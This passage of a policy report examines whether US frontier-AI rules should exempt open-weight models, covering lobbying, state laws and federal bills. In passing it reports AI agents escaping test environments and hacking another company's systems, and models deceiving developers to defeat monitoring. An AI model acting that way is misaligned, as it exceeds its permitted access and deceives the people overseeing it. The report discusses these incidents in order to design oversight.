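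Chinese companies seem to value that access. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, said in 2025 that being open was necessary "right now for people to use our models", according to Uren. When DHS published its order against DeepSeek, China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to recent American sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets.

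This leverage has limits. Free downloads bring a developer little money directly, so losing them may hurt less than losing paying customers or chips. Cutting off access would also hurt the United States. Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for security work, as Hugging Face found. Pressure can also deter the United States, which held back in June to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

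The existing exemption leaves officials some leverage. It applies to a voluntary review that Chinese companies were unlikely to join, and it did not prevent the DHS order or the chip rule. A statute that protected all open-weight models from restrictions would limit officials much more.

The Chinese government is the only one with direct power over Moonshot or DeepSeek before they publish, and it has not decided how to use that power. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has yet to choose a balance between them. In October, China's commerce ministry announced that it would add 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

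Uren expects the Chinese government to become uneasy about releasing powerful hacking tools that anyone can use, including against China. If he is right, the US and Chinese governments may both want models with these capabilities tested before publication. American negotiators would find it awkward to ask China for such tests while the United States exempted its own open-weight developers from them.

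## Competition, lobbying and the incentive to change release form

A rule that covers only closed-source developers would add costs for companies that sell access to their models and spare those that publish weights. Supporters expect this to protect small developers and keep prices down. Critics reply that it would favour one business model and might help Chinese companies most. Many of the companies in this debate would gain or lose from the rule, and they lobbied Washington hard in July 2026.

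### The economic case for an exemption

Many compliance costs are fixed. A developer has to prepare documents, arrange secure access for officials and pay specialists however many customers it has. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* If a review cost $2 million (an invented figure), Anthropic would take about 16 minutes to bring in that much revenue, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million a year would take more than five weeks. Delay also hurts a start-up with only one model more than a large company, which can keep selling its older ones.

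This argument would be stronger if open-weight developers were mostly small, but Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba all publish weights. A start-up that sold access to a closed frontier model would face the review, while Meta could publish an equally capable model without one. Exempting small companies would address the cost problem more directly. Amodei told critics in August that many of the rules Anthropic had supported spared companies with low revenue or small training budgets, Kahn reports.

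Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge. When only one company holds a model's weights, it sets the price, but hosts of a published model can undercut one another. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it. Closed developers already face this pressure. Kimi K3 outranked Claude Opus 4.8 on a public leaderboard at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

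Amodei replies that open weights only partly reduce the concentration of economic power, because training and running the models still takes a lot of computing power. Competition also depends on open-weight models being available, and a month of testing would not take them off the market. The argument for exempting them would be much stronger if the rule were so burdensome that developers stopped publishing weights.

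### An advantage for one business model

Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One charges for access, and the other publishes the weights and makes its money from cloud services, chips or advertising. A closed-only rule delays the first company's product but not the second's. Even if the second company deserves some help because free weights benefit everyone, government could give that help without waiving a safety test. The signatories of the July open letter, for example, asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

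Chinese companies might gain most, because they publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that the United States has no alternative at the price and performance customers want. It described open-weight distribution as a Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee compared this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked.

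The exemption can explain little of the popularity of Chinese models so far, because they were popular before August and American closed developers face only a short, voluntary review. A binding rule that delayed closed American models for months would give Moonshot and DeepSeek a bigger advantage.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and AI investor, cites the threat from China to argue against reviewing any models. He wrote in August that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". The objection would still apply to a rule covering only closed models, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to wait for approval while China's Moonshot would not.

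### The dispute of July 2026

Sacks had been making this kind of argument since at least October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage.

Open-weight developers were also asking for favourable treatment before the letter. At a June 9, 2026 meeting on the federal framework, a representative of the start-up Reflection AI argued that open models should have exemptions based on their capabilities, according to an account quoted in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). The company had not yet released a public model. On July 12, Lambert expected officials to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models much more capable than GLM-5.2. He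 thought open models lacked a "central economic champion", a large company with enough at stake to defend them.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. The next day Sacks told Axios that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Parts of the administration revived the idea of banning advanced Chinese models. Axios wrote in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that a ban could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic".

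Both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic stressed that developers cannot withdraw them after release, while OpenAI warned against distillation and wanted open models to fit within a national framework, which it had not spelled out. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, reported that both were also lobbying for federal reviews to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June, more than OpenAI, and only the largest technology companies spent more.

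On July 24 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both missing from the list. The companies joined in stages:

- **At launch:** 25 organisations signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Reflection AI.
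- **Within about a day:** OpenAI was among 32 signatories counted in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).
- **Over the weekend:** Google joined, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).
- **By the time the list closed:** More than 270 companies and organisations had signed, Microsoft reports, among them Amazon and SpaceX.
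- **Never:** Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The letter was easy for a closed developer to sign. It does not mention China and takes no position on testing before release. It defends distillation as a common way to improve models but distinguishes it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, so OpenAI could sign without dropping its complaints about Chinese developers. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

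On July 27, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Amodei replied the same day in a statement for Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses, but doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He also wrote that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg made his own case for wide access to AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

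The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating how to intervene in the market for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration backed off for the time being after the industry objected. On August 4, eleven days after the letter, officials showed companies a framework that exempted open-weight models. The letter may have helped, but it had not asked for that exemption. Reflection AI had asked for one in June, and Sacks already favoured open models.

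### What each side stands to gain

| Party | Main source of income from AI | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More developers and users of models, who all need computing power |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to closed models | Fewer free or cheap rivals as they prepare to sell shares to the public |
| Google | Closed models and cloud services | Mixed: open models undercut one business and bring customers to the other |
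| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud services | More models to host |
| Meta | Its own apps, plus access to closed models | Cheap AI that makes its other products more valuable |
| Reflection AI and similar start-ups | Services built around open weights | Lower costs and faster release |
| Business software companies | Products built on other companies' models | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |

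Nvidia also has a direct quarrel with Anthropic. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China, which would cost Nvidia sales, whereas the letter's signatories asked for policies that would increase demand for chips. Closed laboratories would prefer a review that covers their competitors, because if only the leaders have to wait 30 days, companies just behind them get an extra month to catch up.

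These interests justify some suspicion of both sides' claims, but they do not show which policy is right. Open weights can help defenders even though Nvidia profits from them, and Anthropic can be right that nobody can recall a published model.

### How strong the capture argument is

Sacks argues that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which drives out start-ups and open models. In August he called voluntary safety standards a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He expects an industry body to set voluntary standards that the government later makes compulsory, which would disadvantage open models.

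Lambert, whose newsletter signed the letter, has a narrower complaint about distillation. He says Anthropic provides little technical evidence for its reports that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities, yet recommends policies that would protect its own sales. He thinks a company that considers its models so dangerous should first secure its own service against such copying.

Anthropic's proposals only partly fit the argument. In June it asked for the government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. That power would apply to Anthropic too, and its penalties would be among the largest. Amodei says the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. But a rule that applies equally to everyone could still favour closed developers, even if nobody designed it to. If a test takes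 a model's safeguards into account, closed developers will pass more easily, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

If Anthropic's lobbying is evidence of regulatory capture, the exemption for open-weight models may be too. Companies that profit from open weights lobbied for favourable treatment, and their models were exempt from review.

Kahn adds that rules can raise costs and favour large firms without ending competition. Restaurant chains can probably follow food safety rules more easily than independent restaurants, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Frontier AI has far fewer competitors, so losing one or two would matter more, but the comparison shows why critics need evidence of how large the burden is.

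### What Huang and the software industry want

Huang supports open models, but he also wants laboratories to keep control of their systems. Asked about OpenAI's rogue agents on Ezra Klein's podcast in September, he said that companies should not ship products that are not ready. He added that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported third-party safety auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

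Huang's demand for containment goes further than the federal review because it would cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began. It would apply whether or not a developer plans to publish a model's weights. At release, the demand could be hard for open-weight developers to meet, because they give up control of a model when they publish its weights. Huang also expects the computing power used for evaluation to grow tenfold, which would benefit Nvidia.

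Klein pointed out that more than 1,300 laboratory employees had signed a letter saying that competition keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Huang disagreed, saying that nobody forces companies to ship untested products. If the employees are right, voluntary restraint will not be enough, and a rule that binds competitors equally would make it easier for each company to slow down.

In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that these models benefit industries across the economy, including by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

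BSA had set out its reasoning in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). It wants federal agencies to judge products on performance and security, without ruling out those built on open models. It also wants policymakers to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". This principle counts against both special restrictions on open weights and special duties for closed models. The trade group's argument mainly supports preserving access to open-weight models, which is a separate policy from exempting them from testing.

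### Publishing weights to escape a duty

If publishing a model's weights removes a regulatory duty, some developers may publish to avoid it. Whether this is profitable depends on how much compliance costs and how much the developer earns by keeping the model closed.

Suppose a model will sell for a year before a better one replaces it. Its developer expects to earn $300 million by selling exclusive access, or $250 million by publishing the weights and selling hosting and other products. If a review delays the closed launch, the developer loses $25 million for each month of delay. A delay of more than two months would therefore cancel the $50 million advantage of keeping the model closed and make publishing more profitable.

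A leading company would lose much more by publishing its model. If exclusive access were worth $10 billion and publication $2 billion, the delay would have to exceed nine months for publishing to be more profitable. So a closed-only rule would probably not lead OpenAI or Anthropic to give away their best models. The incentive to publish would be strongest for companies just behind them, whose models are powerful enough to fall under the rule but earn less.

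Stricter rules for closed models would increase the incentive to publish model weights instead. A voluntary 30-day review gives a developer little reason to do so, since it can decline the review, but a law that could delay or block a release would give it a much stronger reason. Developers that expected to fail the tests would be among the most likely to publish, so the law could encourage the permanent release of the models that most needed review.

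Meta published Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. A developer could publish weights and still charge its most valuable customers, so it would give up less revenue to avoid a closed-only rule. Lawmakers who wanted such a rule would have to decide how permissive a licence must be to qualify for the exemption.

One way to remove the incentive is to stop exempting open-source frontier models. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not those it classifies as carrying systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Developers of such models therefore cannot avoid those duties by publishing the weights.

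### What happened to Muse Spark 1.2

Meta's plans looked like a test of this worry. Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, but Meta planned to release version 1.2 with open weights, which would exempt it from the August framework.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Meta launches the first Muse Spark as a closed model, and Zuckerberg promises that the family will include open ones |
| Early June | Trump signs the executive order on model reviews |
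| August 4 | Officials show companies the framework that exempts open-weight models |
| September 2 | Meta releases the closed Muse Spark 1.3, leaves its weights undecided and still plans to publish those of 1.2 |
| October 12 | Meta releases Muse Wonder, its more capable closed model |
| October 15 | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open |

Meta carried out the plan, but the timing does little to suggest that it was avoiding review. Zuckerberg made his promise about two months before the executive order, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The review was voluntary, and a company that wanted to escape scrutiny would have had more reason to publish its strongest models, which Meta kept closed. By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was behind 1.3 and Wonder, so it might not have counted as state of the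 art even without the exemption.

Meta also had ordinary business reasons to publish. In July, Lambert argued that companies such as Meta and Microsoft benefit from giving models away because cheap AI increases demand for their other products. He also thought that a capable American open-weight model would weaken the case for banning Chinese ones.

Meta says it evaluated the model under its own safety framework and does not mention a federal review. Under a law that covered only closed models, it could still have legally done the same with a model that officials considered dangerous.

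A developer that planned a closed release but switched to open weights after a binding rule appeared would be better evidence of avoidance. Officials could also watch for companies that publish weights just before a duty takes effect, or in a form that few customers can use. The United States has no binding closed-only rule yet, so developers have had little reason to change release form to avoid one.

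### When developers want to be reviewed

Nolan reports that some small developers instead worry that customers will treat a federal review as a seal of approval and choose "government-approved" closed models. Others think the exemption will help companies trying to catch up.

Both could be right about different customers. A bank or hospital may pay more for a reviewed model because it has to justify its choice to regulators, while a small software company may care mostly about price. The wide use of Chinese models, which have no American approval, suggests that many businesses will accept a model without it. The secrecy of the federal framework also weakens any advantage for closed developers, since customers cannot easily learn which models officials reviewed or what they found.

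If passing a review helps sell a model, fewer companies will publish weights to avoid review. In the example of the $300 million model, a three-month delay made publishing $25 million more profitable than staying closed. If approval brought in more than $25 million in extra sales, the developer would stay closed and accept the delay. Approval would have to be public and credible to have this effect, and officials would have to refuse it to some models.

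Officials could let open-weight developers volunteer for the same review and publish the results. This would help small companies reassure customers, if the government paid most of the cost. Developers that expected a bad result could still release their models without a review.

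## What federal bills and state laws do with open models

The August framework's definitions exempt open-weight models. The state laws and the main bills in Congress instead apply based on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or how dangerous the model is. Published descriptions of the three state laws and the three strongest federal bills mention no exemption for open weights. Publishing the weights still affects how these measures would work, because the developer can then no longer carry out some of the duties, such as switching a model off.

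### California's law

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, the figure the Biden administration used in its export control on closed weights. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

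Neither definition depends on how a company releases its model. Under the statute, deploying a model means making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing weights. Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it is deployed, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

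The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model has to do so in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
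- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is much narrower on hacking than the National Security Agency's benchmark under the June executive order. If a gang directed a model throughout a billion-dollar attack, the definition might not cover it because people were supervising the model. California therefore treats AI hacking mainly as a kind of loss of control.

The law does more about loss of control. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. These duties cover unreleased models, so they apply long before the federal review would begin. They apply to Meta whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

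Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most categories of incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents met that test.

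California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. A leading company takes in that much within minutes, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and registration has opened.

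Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework before releasing a model as easily for open-weight developers as for closed ones.

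The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements do not amount to licensing, so a developer that published an honest account of a dangerous model could still release the model unless another law prohibited it.

### Which open-weight developers the thresholds catch

The compute threshold may exclude many open-weight models without mentioning them. Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and the number of tokens in its training text. Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the estimate. For example, a hypothetical model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^24 operations,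 roughly one-fourteenth of California's threshold. The law would not cover this model, regardless of its developer's wealth or the model's hacking ability.

Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba each earn far more than California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, so any of them would face the state's full duties for a model above the compute threshold. Enforcing those duties against Alibaba would be harder. A start-up below the revenue threshold would have lighter duties even if its model exceeded the compute threshold, whether it sold access or published the weights.

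SB 53 counts both the original training run and later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A business that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it slightly might therefore count as having trained a frontier model itself. A court would probably hesitate to put a frontier developer's duties on a company that did a few hours of fine-tuning, but the wording could support that reading. The question rarely arises with closed models because their developers control who can fine-tune them.

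### Duties that publication limits

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four common elements in state and international laws on frontier AI: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all the laws it examined also require developers to protect model weights and systems against unauthorised access. An open-weight developer can do all of this before release. Afterwards its position depends on the duty:

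| Duty | Example | What an open-weight developer can do after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and model report | California | Comply fully, though the report describes only the original version |
| Protect weights from theft | California | Protect its next model; California's duty covers "unreleased" weights |
| Report incidents | California and New York | Report what it learns, but it cannot see most private use |
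| Accept an independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Open its own conduct and records to the auditor |
| Suspend or shut down a model | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop only the copies it runs |
| Obey an emergency order | SAFE AI Act | Withdraw its own download, leaving other copies in use |
| Limit automated research | SAFE AI Act | Comply fully in developing its next model |

California's duty to keep model weights secret covers only "unreleased" weights. A duty covering all weights would have banned open-weight frontier models. Incident reporting rules need a similar adjustment for open models if they are to cover more than a developer's own tests, since hosts and large users will often know about an incident before the developer does.

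When a developer publishes a model, the duties that stop working are mostly those for dealing with a model already in use. Duties that cover training and internal research are almost unaffected.

### The SAFE AI Act

Three serious frontier AI bills are before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

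Hashim and colleagues judge the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act to be the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs presented the bill partly as a response to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

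The bill addresses loss of control more directly than any other. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require a developer to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. It could also set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

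These powers would work equally well on a company that planned to publish its weights, but the bill's liability rule would be harder to apply. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as in the Hugging Face break-in. If an altered copy of a downloaded agent attacked someone a year after publication, a court might have to decide whether it was still the original developer's model. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that government should not make developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build". Congress could meet much of this objection by limiting liability to systems the developer runs and to faults already present in the version it published.

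Timing may be the bill's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR has measured the length of tasks that AI completes doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow 32-fold before those measures took effect. If recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones hold, open-weight models would by then have overtaken the closed models that existed when the bill passed.

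### The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although that approach is voluntary and its August definition excludes open weights.

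For an open-weight developer, the licence would come before publication, when it is most useful, but it would also be the greatest burden. The Washington Examiner article opposes requiring federal permission to publish weights, and a licence to publish is the kind of rule most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In September, Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require them at every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors could watch for loss of control months before anyone applied for a licence.

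The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, shortly after the executive order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft covered frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. It would have required them to publish a framework, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by CAISI-licensed organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft mentioned open models mainly as a subject for study, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that it included several cybersecurity studies focused on them.

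In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its duties varied with the developer's size and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, defended the distinction by size, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

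Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills now under discussion, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

How each version treats state law matters a good deal for open weights:

- **June draft:** It would have overridden state rules on training, evaluating and releasing frontier models for three years, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law firm DLA Piper thought it could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).
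- **July bill:** It would have overridden state laws permanently, on the reading of the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.
- **December revision:** Stronger state laws would survive.

Whether Congress overrides state laws could matter as much to open-weight developers as whether it explicitly exempts them from a federal rule. If Congress passed a rule covering only closed models and overrode state laws, Meta would have no federal or state safety duties for an open-weight model. If Congress passed the same rule but left state laws alone, Meta would still have to publish a framework in California and accept an audit in Illinois.

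None of these bills is close to becoming law. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

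### Kill switches

One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, leaves out open-weight models through the kind of duty it imposes. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

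In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out several weaknesses. The maximum fine is around $20 million a day, which a leading company could afford if the alternative was to stop selling its model. The revenue test is based on past revenue, so a new model would not be covered on its first day, when he thinks it is most dangerous. And because the bill applies only to models that someone hosts, it does not cover open-weight models. He says they get special treatment "by virtue of being inherently unsafe in this way".

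Supporters of open weights fear that a later Congress or regulator might widen the definition and impose a duty that open-weight developers could not meet, in effect banning open models. Mowshowitz replies that the government already has other ways to ban them if it wants to. A fairer extension would cover the cloud companies that host large open-weight models.

### Other proposals in Congress

Senate negotiators spent September on a separate draft bill that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and the Reuters report behind the story named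 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them.

The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz described the risks at issue as biological and nuclear. If the final text followed that description, it might do little about hacking or loss of control. Days later, a group of organisations led by AI safety advocates sent senators a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It urged them to include binding standards written by government, mandatory independent audits and examination of models before internal deployment, and to preserve stronger state laws.

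Anthropic has since sent lawmakers its own draft. It would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, whether through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), which cites Politico. The thresholds match California's, but blocking a launch is a much heavier consequence than the disclosure California requires.

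The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The ban covers what a developer builds, so it would apply even if the developer promised to publish the weights. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed the Sanders bill alongside Kennedy's and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley, with no timetable for a vote on any of them.

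A bill that advanced in Congress in early September would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill does not conflict with any of the safety bills.

### Whether a law can spare every open release

Mowshowitz doubts that any serious safety law could satisfy the firmest defenders of open weights. He was discussing the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which he had not yet read in full. An early critic accepted that the bill would not kill open source but called it awful because the regulator could later change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that no bill can both address catastrophic risks, including cyber threats, and let anyone publish any open model regardless of what officials later decide.

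He also repeats the reply from the bill's defenders that, in practice, it places no restrictions on open models and imposes expensive requirements on closed laboratories. He complains that this never changes the critics' minds. The reply doesn't address their worry about what a future regulator might do. By making it, he also concedes much of his own point, because a bill that places no restrictions on open models does little about the danger from them.

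The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* offers a stronger reply for some risks. It argues that the main obstacles to building chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lie outside the model, in skills, laboratory access, materials and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Government could tighten controls there without restricting any open release. This approach works badly for hacking, which needs no laboratory or special materials.

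Loss of control during development is another exception to Mowshowitz's dilemma, because a law can require monitoring inside laboratories and limit automated research while still letting a developer publish whatever it has safely finished. The dilemma is therefore most convincing for risks that follow release, especially cyber risk.

Congress could also ease critics' fear that the thresholds will move by fixing them in the statute. Open-weight developers would know whether the rule covered them, and only another act of Congress could change the thresholds to cover more of them. But thresholds that are hard to change would soon be out of date at the current pace of AI progress.

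### A safe harbour in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute proposed a different kind of bargain in October 2026. Its "safe harbor" would protect companies from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It would not excuse an open-weight model from safety rules. The leading laboratories want this protection so that they can work together on security threats, and Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this sort. The Manhattan Institute would attach a condition:

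1. A laboratory chooses to claim the antitrust protection.
2. It can then cooperate with rivals on safety and against the theft and distillation of frontier models.
3. In return, it commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
4. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each version, and the laboratory publishes the weights once the model passes.
5. Cloud companies compete to host the published models, which gives customers a cheap American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek.

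The proposal reverses the federal framework's treatment of open weights by requiring a model to pass a review before its developer publishes it. The proposal is evidence that someone can strongly favour open weights and still want independent tests before release.

A laboratory that wanted the antitrust protection but not competition from its own free model might be content to see that model fail. It could also meet the schedule with a version too weak to attract many users. Officials would need to define "capable", perhaps by comparison with the best Chinese open-weight model. They would also need to decide what a laboratory owes after a failure and whether evaluators should test maliciously fine-tuned versions.

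The bargain would do nothing about companies that don't want the protection. Moonshot could keep publishing models without testing them, and so could an American start-up that doesn't want to cooperate with its rivals. The test before publication also doesn't cover internal research, so the proposal would need to accompany a law on loss of control.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | Treatment of open weights | Status in December 2026 |
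|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as closed models | In force |
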